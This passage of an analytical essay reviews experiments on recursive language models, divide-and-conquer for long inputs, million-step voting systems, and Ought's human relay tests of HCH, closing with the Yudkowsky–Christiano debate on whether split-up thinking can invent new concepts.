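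Instead of using keywords, the root could have printed the list 100 lines at a time, labelled each batch itself and saved the labels in a variable. The list has about 3,200 entries, so this would take about 32 turns and fit in GPT-5's window. The result shows what GPT-5 did without sub-calls, which may be worse than what a single node could do.

Keeping the text out of the model's window seems to help even when the text would fit. Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that could run code and make sub-calls but kept the text in its own window. It scored 40 on OOLONG and 28 on OOLONG-Pairs, well below the RLM.

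Sub-calls also don't have to cover the whole input. In one OOLONG run, Qwen3-Coder had to determine whether a list of 3,182 questions had more about definitions than about numbers. Its code set out to label only the first 1,000 and compared the totals. The answer was correct, and the run cost $0.38. This shortcut was sensible for this question but wouldn't work for an exact count.

### Deeper trees

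When Zhang and colleagues allowed three levels of sub-calls instead of one, GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58 to 76. This was 32 points (about two standard errors) above its score with code alone, and far above the 6.5 that Claude Code scored with the list in a file. The result is their best evidence that a tree can do something a single node with tools does not, though it comes from 20 questions.

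Qwen3-Coder's results are more mixed:

| Levels of sub-calls | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 46 | 44 | 17 | 43 |
| 1 | 56 | 45 | 48 | 23 | 43 |
| 2 | 54 | 68 | 26 | 19 | 42 |
| 3 | 44 | 69 | 32 | 21 | 41 |

Going from one level of recursion to two or three lowered Qwen3-Coder's scores on three of the four tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder makes many more of them than GPT-5, and in a deeper tree the sub-calls also have to write code, so an error at any level can spoil the returned answer.

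This explanation is incomplete, because the clearest effect of depth in the table is positive. On BrowseComp-Plus, the second level added 23 points, more than four standard errors. A sub-call with its own Python session can search its slice of the documents instead of reading the whole slice, and this advantage may have outweighed the extra errors on this task. Averaged over the four tasks, depth made almost no difference.

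Some of these problems come from a lack of training with the system. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on about a thousand of Qwen3-Coder's runs, after correcting common mistakes in them. Its score as an RLM rose from 24 to 32 on OOLONG and from 2 to 14 on BrowseComp-Plus.

### Independent tests

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran the RLM software with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. He used 20 questions per test and ran each one once. The OOLONG lists had at most 65,536 tokens, so the test concerns inputs that fit:

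| | DeepSeek, needle search | Kimi, needle search | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 100 | 100 | 0 | 87 |
| One level of sub-calls | 85 | 90 | 42 | 60 |
| Two levels | 70 | 90 | 34 | 55 |

DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42 is evidence about formatting and very little about reasoning, although Wang presents it as confirmation that RLMs improve reasoning. According to his own notes, the plain model had found the answers but got no credit because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Kimi's loss of 27 points is about two standard errors, although formatting mistakes contributed to that too. In one run, Kimi returned a line of code that would have printed the answer.

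Wang also concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink". With 20 questions, none of the differences between one level of recursion and two is much more than one standard error. The evidence that deeper recursion is slower is much stronger. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds for a needle search by itself, 89 seconds with one level of sub-calls and 345 seconds with two. In one of the slow runs, DeepSeek was asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text and answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

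*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) covers a wider range of lengths, from thousands to millions of tokens. On inputs under 131,000 tokens, the standard RLM often did worse than the plain model. Zhang and colleagues found that an RLM helped GPT-5 on inputs of about 16,000 tokens or more, so the length at which an RLM starts to help probably varies a lot between models and tasks.

### Coding agents as rivals

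Another comparison on OOLONG gave a different result from Zhang and colleagues' comparison. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites scores that Cao and colleagues measured with GPT-5 on 199 OOLONG questions, with inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 alone scored 59, the RLM scored 64, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 72 without any sub-calls.

Codex's lead over the RLM is about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that sub-calls add 20 points over code alone. One possible reason for the difference is that the 199 questions come from more kinds of list. Some ask which messages are spam, and keywords are probably a more reliable sign of spam than of whether a question is about a person or a place.

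Lumer and colleagues then built a tree in which every node is a full coding agent. The root writes a script that launches the other agents, and each of them can read files, run code, search the web and launch further agents, up to three levels by default. With GPT-5 in every node, this system scored 81 (95% confidence interval 76 to 87).

The comparison with Codex is a fairer test of what a tree adds than the comparison with GPT-5 alone, because Codex also had code and files. The paper's confidence interval for the 10-point lead treats Codex's score as exact. If we allow for the uncertainty in both scores, the lead is still a little over two standard errors. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, because the two systems also differ in tools and instructions.

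Lumer and colleagues overstate some of their results. They write that both versions of their system beat Codex's 72 at 4 million tokens, but only the Claude Sonnet 4.5 version did, with 77. The GPT-5 version scored 67, and the 72 is Codex's average over all lengths. They also write that an RLM can't run code, which is true of its default sub-calls but not of its root. They didn't measure what their trees cost with GPT-5, which matters because a script can launch thousands of agents.

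### Training on short inputs

In the experiments so far, nearly all the models had not been trained to work as RLMs. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in four setups: by itself, with code, as a coding agent with sub-agents, and as an RLM. They rewarded good answers on short inputs, then tested each version on longer ones.

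For MRCR, the search through a long conversation, the training inputs had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and the test inputs had 2 to 4 million. Code alone produced a large improvement on MRCR and Graphwalks, because a program that solves the short version also solves the long one. On OOLONG, the lists grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. No simple program can label the entries, and the RLM did best on this task.

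The plain model often improved more than the RLM on the short training inputs, but less of its improvement carried over to long ones. The researchers attribute this to the input each model call receives. A longer list is a kind of input the plain model was not trained on, whereas an RLM can cut the list into slices of the same size as before and make more sub-calls. On OOLONG, the researchers found that the sub-calls' labels were about as accurate for long lists as for short ones.

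The coding agent could delegate too, but it learned methods that only worked on short inputs, such as having its sub-agents read a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists by hand. So the root needs not only sub-calls but also a way of using them that still works on longer inputs, which it has to learn.

Training the RLM on 32,000-token lists of questions also improved its performance on 132,000-token lists of possible spam. Two of the three researchers also created the RLM, so an independent replication would be valuable.

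### Better nodes or more of them

A single model with a larger or better context window may do as well as a tree of calls. In tests by Bertsch and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, which accepts about a million tokens, scored 62 on OOLONG at 128,000 tokens without code or sub-calls. The RLM with GPT-5 scored 56 at almost the same length. The two tests used different selections of lists, so we can't say which system is better, but the newer model alone seems to match most or all of the 12-point gain that GPT-5 got from being run as an RLM.

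Trees could still be useful, because the newer model can be a node in one. To find out how much a stronger model still gains from a tree, we would need to test it on the same lists both alone and as an RLM. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested GPT-6 Astra, which is far stronger than GPT-5, but only as an RLM.

### When splitting should help

Splitting a text reduces the confusion that comes with length, but it can also separate facts that belong together. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, turn this trade-off into a formula. Let ρ be the fraction of the ideal score that a system achieves. It is the product of three fractions:

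ρ = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model).

- ρ(task) is what remains if every slice gets a perfect answer and the best possible merger combines them. It is low if the task depends on connections between slices.
- ρ(merging) is how much of that the actual merger keeps.
- ρ(model) is how much is left once the real answers, with their mistakes, replace the perfect ones.

In the search for the engineer, a leaf that reports only names and leaves out "from the works upriver" lowers ρ(task). A root that has both lists of names and picks the wrong name lowers ρ(merging), and a leaf that overlooks a name lowers ρ(model). If the three fractions are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system gets their product, about 68% of the ideal score.

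Xu and colleagues define the loss as L = −log ρ, which turns the product into a sum:

L = L(task) + L(merging) + L(model).

With natural logarithms, the example gives 0.11 + 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.38. Splitting helps if this total is smaller than the loss of a single model that reads everything.

In one task, models from 2024 had to find a particular number in a list of 128,000 tokens, such as the second smallest. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was right 9% of the time when it read the whole list and 57% of the time when the list was split into slices of 16,000 tokens. Splitting also reduced its loss from 2.41 to 0.56. GPT-4o, a stronger model, was right 33% of the time when it read the whole list, which is less often than Llama with slices.

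That result depends on asking the right question about each slice. If there are eight slices and every worker reports the second smallest number in its own slice, the second smallest number in the whole list is reported only when the smallest is in the same slice. In seven cases out of eight, the two are in different slices, and no way of merging the reports can recover the answer. The researchers had another model write the instructions, which were for each worker to report the two smallest numbers in its slice.

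The results for Llama on four tasks show how much the benefit varies:

| Task, 128,000 tokens | Whole text | Slices of 16,000 | Slices of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value that belongs to a key | 15 | 100 | 91 |
| Find the k-th smallest or largest number | 9 | 57 | 39 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 56 | 63 | 41 |
| Name a masked speaker in a script | 18 | 7 | 17 |

Splitting made the last task harder because the clues to a speaker's identity are spread through the script, in how the characters talk to each other, and a worker with one slice gets too few of them. For the open questions, slices of 16,000 tokens worked best. Slices of 1,000 tokens scored 44, and cutting the text in half was worse than not cutting it at all. Overlapping neighbouring slices by 1,000 tokens lowered the best score from 63 to 54.

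The best size is hard to predict, but finding it may take little compute. For Llama's open questions, Xu and colleagues picked the same one when they tried each size on just five of the texts as when they searched using all the texts.

They also argue that beyond some length, splitting a text into fixed-size slices must give a lower total loss than using a single model, provided that the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with length and the loss per slice has a limit. The number of slices grows linearly with length, so their total loss grows at most linearly.

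The first assumption doesn't always hold. Llama's loss on the lookup task grew 20-fold when the text doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. But GPT-5-mini's scores on OOLONG fell from 85 to 41 between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, so its loss grew only about 5.5-fold while the length grew 16-fold. Over that range, the argument is no reason to expect splitting to do better.

Splitting can still help in such cases, because mistakes in different slices don't always accumulate. When Llama looked for a small number in eight slices, only the slices that contained the smallest numbers mattered much. It got 57% right, about the same as the 55% it scored on a single list of 16,000 tokens. If the task had required correct answers from all eight slices, it would have succeeded less than 1% of the time.

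An RLM has an advantage over the system that Xu and colleagues tested because its root can read part of the text before choosing how to split it, and can try again if the replies don't fit together. Its code can also merge counts without error. On OOLONG, it could label every entry separately and lose nothing from splitting or merging, so its score would depend only on how well the sub-calls label single questions. To identify the masked speaker, it would first have to work out which scenes belong together, which may require reading most of the script.

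## Experiments with reasoning too long for one model call

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The question fits in a few lines, but at ten tokens per move, writing out the solution takes about 10 million tokens, as many as the documents about the bridge and the dam contain.

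Keeping the prompt outside the context window doesn't help with a puzzle like this, because the model's own reasoning fills the window. A person in HCH has a similar problem when she can read the question in seconds but has only 15 minutes to think. If she moved a disk every two seconds, she would make 450 moves, and more than 2,300 other people would have to continue after her.

### How errors build up

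If a job takes 1,000 steps and each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

Voting improves this a great deal. Suppose three workers do each step independently and the majority answer goes forward. At least two of them are right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997,

so the chance that all 1,000 steps come out right rises to about 0.74, for three times the work.

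But copies of one model often fail on the same tasks, as METR found with GPT-5, and copies of Hugh probably would too. Suppose each worker is still right 99% of the time, but every copy gets the same step wrong on average once in 1,000 steps. The chance of finishing without an error drops from 0.74 to 0.29. Adding voters can't raise it above 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, because voting can't correct a mistake that every copy makes.

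### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

The system, MAKER, makes separate calls for every move. Each call receives the current position and returns one move and the resulting position, which goes to the next call. MAKER works like Ought's chain of workers, but with the task divided into the smallest possible steps.

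For each move, the system keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. Let p be the chance that a single call is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with each other. If p is above 0.5, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million moves, giving a 34% chance of solving the puzzle. With k = 4, it is wrong about once in 96 million moves, and the chance rises to 99%. This takes a little over four calls per move, because the first four answers agree about 96% of the time. Taking the majority of seven answers for every move would use more calls and solve the puzzle only 70% of the time. Even if one call in ten were wrong, k = 8 would give a 98% chance of solving it with about ten calls per move.

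Voting works here because each vote is about one move. If a single call had to make 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy on each, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the votes would rarely include a correct answer.

To reduce shared errors, MAKER also discards any answer that shows signs of error, such as one in the wrong format. Many systems try to repair these answers, but Meyerson and colleagues argue that an answer in the wrong format may well contain other mistakes.

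Fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough for this puzzle. A model mainly needs to be likely to give the right answer at each step, with no wrong answer more likely. If most copies get a step wrong, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

The puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved has a well-known algorithm, so a model that can run code could solve it with a few lines. They present it as a problem that no single agent can solve, which is true only of an agent that has to work out every move in its own context. They acknowledge that code could solve it and reply that they wanted to test whether model calls can stay reliable over a very long job.

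A more serious limit is that they chose the steps in advance. They describe finding a good way to split a task automatically as a separate, open question. In the Towers of Hanoi, the split is obvious because every step has the same form.

### Training a model to search

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li trained models to split problems themselves by imitating programs that already did this. They first tested the models on SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false in a way that satisfies every condition in a list. They took the questions from an existing benchmark that turns the conditions into short stories.

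Suppose that Anna or Ben must come to a party, Anna and Carl won't both come, and Carl must come. The model first makes a sub-call with the assumption that Anna comes. Carl then can't come, so the sub-call returns "No". The model then makes a sub-call with the assumption that Anna stays at home. Ben and Carl can both come, so this sub-call returns "Yes". In a larger puzzle, each sub-call adds another assumption and makes its own sub-calls. Every call's context includes the original puzzle, so the calls differ only in their assumptions.

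The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on searches of this kind for easy and medium puzzles. They tested it on 100 new puzzles at each level and compared its scores with published results for larger models. The table gives the percentage of correct yes/no answers:

| | Easy (4–19 conditions) | Medium (20–30) | Hard (31–50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88 | 65 | 51 |
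| GPT-4o | 70 | 55 | 49 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The score of 64 on hard puzzles is almost three standard errors above guessing, so the model probably learned something that carries over to longer searches. But if it guesses right half the time when its search goes wrong, that score means it completes only about 28% of hard searches correctly.

The comparison provides little evidence about recursion because the recursive model was trained on worked examples of this exact task, while the larger models were only prompted. To separate the effects of training and recursion, we would need to compare the recursive model with the same small model trained on the same searches in a single context.

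### A fairer comparison on a small Go board

Yang, Srebro and Li made that kind of comparison for Go on a 4 × 4 board. The model has to decide whether the player to move can force a win. An exact solver found the answer and a proof for each position, and the models learned to reproduce the proofs. In the recursive version, a node picks a move and makes a sub-call to determine who wins from the resulting board. The sub-call returns only "Win" or "Lose".

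The researchers trained three models with the same design, the same 3.2 million parameters, the same proofs and the same number of training updates. One kept its whole proof in a single context. Another, PENCIL, also used one context but could erase finished working and keep a summary, much like compaction. The third used sub-calls. All the results below are percentages except those in the last row:

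| | Whole proof in one context | One context with erasing | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof reproduced, familiar lengths | 73.4 | 71.0 | 91.8 |
| Proof reproduced, longer than in training | 1.0 | 5.6 | 38.5 |
| Correct final answer, familiar lengths | 96.9 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| Correct answer with a valid proof, familiar lengths | 81.6 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

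This is much better evidence for recursion than the SAT results, because the models differed only in how they organized their working. The advantage is largest on long proofs, although the recursive model still failed to reproduce more than 60% of those.

On problems of familiar length, the models' final answers are almost equally accurate. But there are only two possible answers, and a model can reach the right one through a bad proof or a shortcut, so the researchers also checked whether every move in the proof was legal and every conclusion followed from the results below it. On that test, the recursive model scores about six points higher than the model that erases its working.

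The longest proof in the test was 16,356 tokens, which would easily fit in a modern context window. The Go results are therefore evidence that small contexts make a long procedure easier to learn, which is a different advantage from the extra computing power in the theorems on recursive models.

### Why a smaller view can help a model learn

The experiments in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* test whether this advantage appears mainly on unfamiliar problems, as the paper's theory predicts. They use arithmetic expressions in which only the last digit of each result counts. Some functions in these expressions call themselves, so a short expression can take a long time to work out. For example, accum_sum(9, 0) adds the numbers from 9 down to 1, making a new call for each number.

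The researchers trained two small models of about 10 million parameters on the same expressions. One read the full record of each calculation, and the other, the recursive model, read one sub-problem at a time. When the test expressions resembled the training ones, the recursive model needed fewer examples to do well, but both models eventually became almost perfect.

In the next test, the training records had at most 595 tokens and the test records could be longer. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

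| Length compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Full-record model |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit to the limit | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| More than 5 times | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Guessing a digit would give a score of about 10. The full-record model also got steadily worse as the calls were nested more deeply than in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate.

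Part of this collapse may come from how the models represent position. Both learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the context, and the full-record model was not trained on positions that only longer records reach. It might have failed there even if it had learned the right rule. The recursive model had a milder version of the same problem. Its longest context in training was 115 tokens, and when the researchers left out test cases with longer contexts, its score in the last row rose from 76.4 to 85.0.

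A test with planted shortcuts avoids most of this problem because it changes the numbers without making the records longer. One version used expressions of the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long calculation. In training, the researchers always chose Y so that the final answer equalled Z. For example, if Z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which counts as 1, so Y is 2 because 1 + 2 = 3. A model that can see the 3 in the record can copy it instead of doing the addition.

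In the test, Y was chosen differently. If Y is 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that copies Z still answers 3. The full-record model answered with Z in 92.7% of cases and was right in only 7%. The recursive model was right in 87.3%. It does the final addition in a context that contains the 1 but not the 3, so it can't copy Z there. It also can't work Z out from the 1, which could equally have come from 1, 3, 7 or 9.

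The researchers tried six shortcuts of this kind, with 300 test expressions each. The recursive model scored between 86% and 99.7%, and the full-record model between 0.3% and 14.7%. In one of the six, the task was to decide whether a number was even. During training, the right answer always matched whether the final answer's position in the record was even or odd. When the researchers reversed this pattern, the full-record model scored 9.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes/no question, which shows that it had learned the shortcut.

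These shortcuts were artificial, and the models were tiny and trained only on this arithmetic, so the results don't show how often a large model picks up such shortcuts from ordinary text. Hiding the rest of the record helps only when the shortcut lies outside the sub-problem. The researchers left out versions in which the sub-problem itself revealed the hidden value, because the recursive model could learn the shortcut in those too. Their guarantee covers only sub-problems that appeared in training, even if the larger problem is new.

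### Problems that GPT-5.2 had to split

Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems made of smaller ones that depend on each other's answers. The root had to work out the split without having trained on examples of how to do it. They used GPT-5.2 alone and as an RLM with one level of sub-calls, and tried each with and without hints on how to divide the work. These are the percentages of problems solved:

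| | GPT-5.2 alone | Alone, with hints | RLM | RLM, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the RLM scored 12 points higher overall than GPT-5.2 alone. It did far better in logic and chess but far worse in mathematics and computer science.

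The table has no run with code but without sub-calls, so we can't tell which of the two produced the gains. Code is the more likely explanation for logic and chess, because a short program can search through chess moves or combinations of true and false without help from a model. Zhang and colleagues also credit the Python session for the RLM's lead over GPT-5.2 alone.

The hints amount to detailed instructions for running a tree:

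1. Ask a sub-call to list the smaller questions and which answers each one needs, without solving any of them.
2. Send out every question whose required answers are known, with those answers pasted in, so that the sub-call needs nothing else.
3. Check each answer before using it, for example by asking again in different words and accepting the answer only if both replies agree.
4. Keep the checked answers in a variable and put the final answer together from them.

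If some questions depend on each other in a circle, the root guesses one answer, works out the rest and checks whether they fit.

The hints also tell the root not to solve anything itself, whether by reasoning or by writing a program. They warn that thinking harder in the Python session "scores ~0%" because the root loses partial results and accumulates sign errors. This may explain why the RLM scored only 5.6 in mathematics without hints.

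If the root followed the instructions, the sub-calls did nearly all of the reasoning in the runs with hints, so the score of 65.6 in those runs is better evidence for sub-calls than the 50.6 without hints. But the hints also added a plan and a system of checks, and the checks alone could prevent many errors. Asking two calls the same question makes an undetected mistake much less likely, unless both make the same one.

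Similar hints, without the parts about sub-calls, lowered the overall score of GPT-5.2 alone by 10 points. Zhang and colleagues think the model gets confused when it has to follow such a plan in a single context, where nothing keeps the sub-problems apart. If they are right, this separation is an advantage of giving each sub-problem a fresh context.

Mathematics is an exception, since GPT-5.2 alone scored 37 and the RLM scored 32 when both had hints on how to split the problem. The gap may be noise, but it gives no reason to think that sub-calls helped once both had hints. Zhang and colleagues write that the RLM with hints beats the plain model in every subject, but they compare it with the plain model without hints.

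Many of these problems are also easier to split than most hard questions. The hints tell the planning sub-call to copy each smaller question word for word, which is possible only if the problem text already contains them. A textbook problem usually states only the final question, and much of the difficulty is working out which smaller questions to ask.

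## Whether the results carry over to people with little time

People with 15 minutes each would also have to work out which smaller questions to ask. To conclude from the RLM results that a tree of such people could answer a question that none of them could answer alone, we need four premises:

1. The question divides into pieces small enough for one person.
2. People can write good sub-questions before anyone understands the whole question.
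3. Answers can be short enough to read quickly and still contain what the asker needs.
4. What works for nodes that can take in little text also works for nodes that have little time.

In many of the experiments with models, the choice of task took care of the first three. An OOLONG list, for example, is already split into lines, and the answer for each line is one of six labels. The most direct evidence about people comes from two experiments by Ought, one that limited participants' time and one that limited what they could read.

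### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers solve programming problems in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, the first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, then took over both.

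The 103 volunteers solved four of the 40 problems they started. They worked for only 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem on average, and a single person would also have failed to solve some of these problems in that time. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person, and it didn't run a rigorous comparison.

How the relays failed is more informative than how many did. The longest relay had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem. They made a lot of progress but left one wrong line of code in the program. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

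One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the whole turn. At 238 words a minute, a person reads 2,380 words in ten minutes and would need 21 minutes for ten pages of 500 words each. The same pages are about 6,700 tokens, or 2.5% of GPT-5's context window. A chain of model calls can therefore rely on notes that a chain of people has no time to read. When it does, a result about limited context doesn't carry over to limited time.

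The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left them a task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But someone had to understand the problem well enough to see that solving it required such a test.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher and critic of HCH, heard a harsher account from another participant, who said that players kept repeating each other's work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. This only partly fits Ought's report, because on at least one solved problem the players built quickly on each other's work. Where the account Wentworth heard is right, a solved problem is evidence only of how much a very good programmer can do in ten minutes, not of how well relays work.

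The relay was also a chain in which everyone saw the original problem. In HCH, most people see only a sub-question.

### Judging an argument from fragments

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested a small tree. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each supported by short quotes. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. The judges never saw the review. Each judged a single step, such as how likely a subclaim was, given a few quotes. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

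At least four people judged each step, and their estimates varied widely. To combine them, Ought took a chosen percentile of the estimates and checked whether it was above a threshold. These are the results for about 50 reviews:

| | Claim only | Claim and quotes | Claim, subclaims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
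| Correct overall | 55% | 65% | 69% |

These are best cases, because the researchers chose the percentile and the threshold for each column after seeing the data. Two other settings gave scores of 59% and 55% in the last column, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The extra level of subclaims added only four points, and Ought says its results don't show whether this level made a difference. Some judges in that version also had more text to read.

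The mistakes show how short answers can leave out what the asker needs. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, they were "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which fits the claim quite well. Someone who read the whole review would have known they were immature adults, because one was a college graduate and other remarks also suggested it. But these remarks were scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal.

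The system had a similar problem with true claims. A reviewer may describe scenes for a paragraph in a way that shows he liked the film, without saying so in any single sentence. Ought attributed half of the system's rejections of true claims to evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree.

The paper expressed hope that larger trees would help, but a rule requiring every step to pass becomes harder to satisfy as a tree grows. The two-level trees had 4.2 steps on average. If steps pass or fail independently, accepting 42% of true claims means that each step passes about 81% of the time. A five-level tree with the same branching would have about 152 steps, and each would have to pass 99.4% of the time to accept the same share. Larger trees would therefore need much more reliable judgments, a way to repair failed steps, or a less strict rule.

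The experiment also left the hardest part, finding the pieces of the argument, to the experts. They had read the whole review and were told to choose claims that suited a two-level argument. The experiment therefore tested how well people judge pieces that someone else has prepared, not whether people with little time could have found those pieces.

### Many short inquiries in place of a long one

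Ajeya Cotra gives an example of a task that is easy to split into pieces. Someone who wants to buy a house would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and cares about dozens of things, such as safety, price and whether she can walk to the shops. With enough time, she would visit every neighbourhood herself. If she had many copies of herself instead, she could send each one to check one feature of one neighbourhood. Other copies would combine the reports on each neighbourhood, and further copies would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

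Checking 20 features of 30 neighbourhoods in each of 200 cities takes 120,000 inquiries. At 15 minutes each, that is 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. The copy who judges a neighbourhood reads only 20 short reports, and 13 rounds of comparisons are enough to choose among the 6,000 neighbourhoods. No one has to think for long, and the result could be close to what one very patient buyer would choose.

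This works because she can list the features before anyone leaves home. But buyers often discover what they care about by looking at houses. After 30 visits, a buyer searching alone might realize that she minds noise more than a long commute, and she would look at every later house differently. In the tree, the copy who visits one street to check its prices doesn't have that experience, and the root can change the questions only if someone reports it.

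Wentworth replied that the example assumes that problems can be split. Cotra agreed that a larger safety scheme would need this assumption to hold, particularly for the question of how good an AI's proposed action is. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, treats the comparison between HCH and one person thinking for a long time mainly as an aid to intuition. He thinks the safety argument requires a large team of non-experts to be as capable as an expert, but doesn't require the team to resemble one person's long reflection.

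A person who thinks for a hundred years also works on one sub-problem at a time, so splitting a problem can't by itself make HCH different. Unlike the people in HCH, she keeps what she learned from each sub-problem, including things she never put into words, and can use it on all the later ones.

### Concepts that take longer than a day to learn

In 2018, MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, published its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique of Christiano's approach, together with Christiano's replies. Christiano had asked him to name something that such a system couldn't do. Yudkowsky imagined agents who each exist for one day, start with arithmetic, and are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization.

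Hessian-free optimization is a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and it works better if the method accounts for how the slope of the error changes as the parameters change. The second derivatives contain that information, but a network with a million parameters has a trillion of them. Hessian-free optimization uses the information without writing them all out. A second derivative can be explained as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without a mathematical grasp of calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design, which is why he chose it.

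He ruled out in advance the answer that the agents might carry out the steps of a program that is itself intelligent, so the theorems about what trees can compute don't meet his challenge.

Yudkowsky was also worried about safety, because if the group understands something that none of its members does, the members' good intentions may have no effect on how the group uses it. He compared them to the person in John Searle's Chinese room, who can't read Chinese but writes fluent replies to Chinese messages by following written rules. That person has no say in the content of the replies, such as what to order for dinner.

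Christiano replied that he didn't assume that good parts always make a good whole. He wanted to start with agents that aren't pursuing anything harmful and combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing a harmful search for some other goal. He accepted that the plan fails if this can't be done, and saw the dispute as being about how far thinking can be split up. He also thought that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers. He wrote that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky would be to "actually run the experiment", though with simpler tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

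RLMs don't provide that experiment. GPT-5 learned calculus in training, so every sub-call starts with it, just as every copy of Hugh starts with Hugh's education. Yudkowsky's challenge concerns concepts that no node starts with and that take longer to learn than the time a node is given. Sorting questions by type, finding the winner of a pageant and solving the Towers of Hanoi require no such concept.

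People can use some ideas without fully understanding them. A worker who has never studied calculus could look up the rule for differentiating a product and apply it correctly. That might be enough to check a calculation in a paper on Hessian-free optimization, but it's hard to see how knowing the rule would lead anyone to look for that method.

### Deciding what to ask

A proof often depends on one idea that the question gives no hint of. To show that there are infinitely many primes, we can take any finite list of primes, multiply them and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the prime factors of the result must be missing from the list. A person with 15 minutes can easily check each of these steps, but nothing in the question suggests multiplying the primes and adding 1.

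Ought proposed that workers ask about methods before they start on the problem. A worker with problem #1 would first ask, "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and get back an approach, #2. She would then ask for the result of applying #2 to #1. With a bigger budget, the group could also ask how best to look for approaches. For a problem halfway through a textbook, Ought suggested translating the relevant chapters into detailed statements that workers could query, though it admitted it wasn't clear how to do this.

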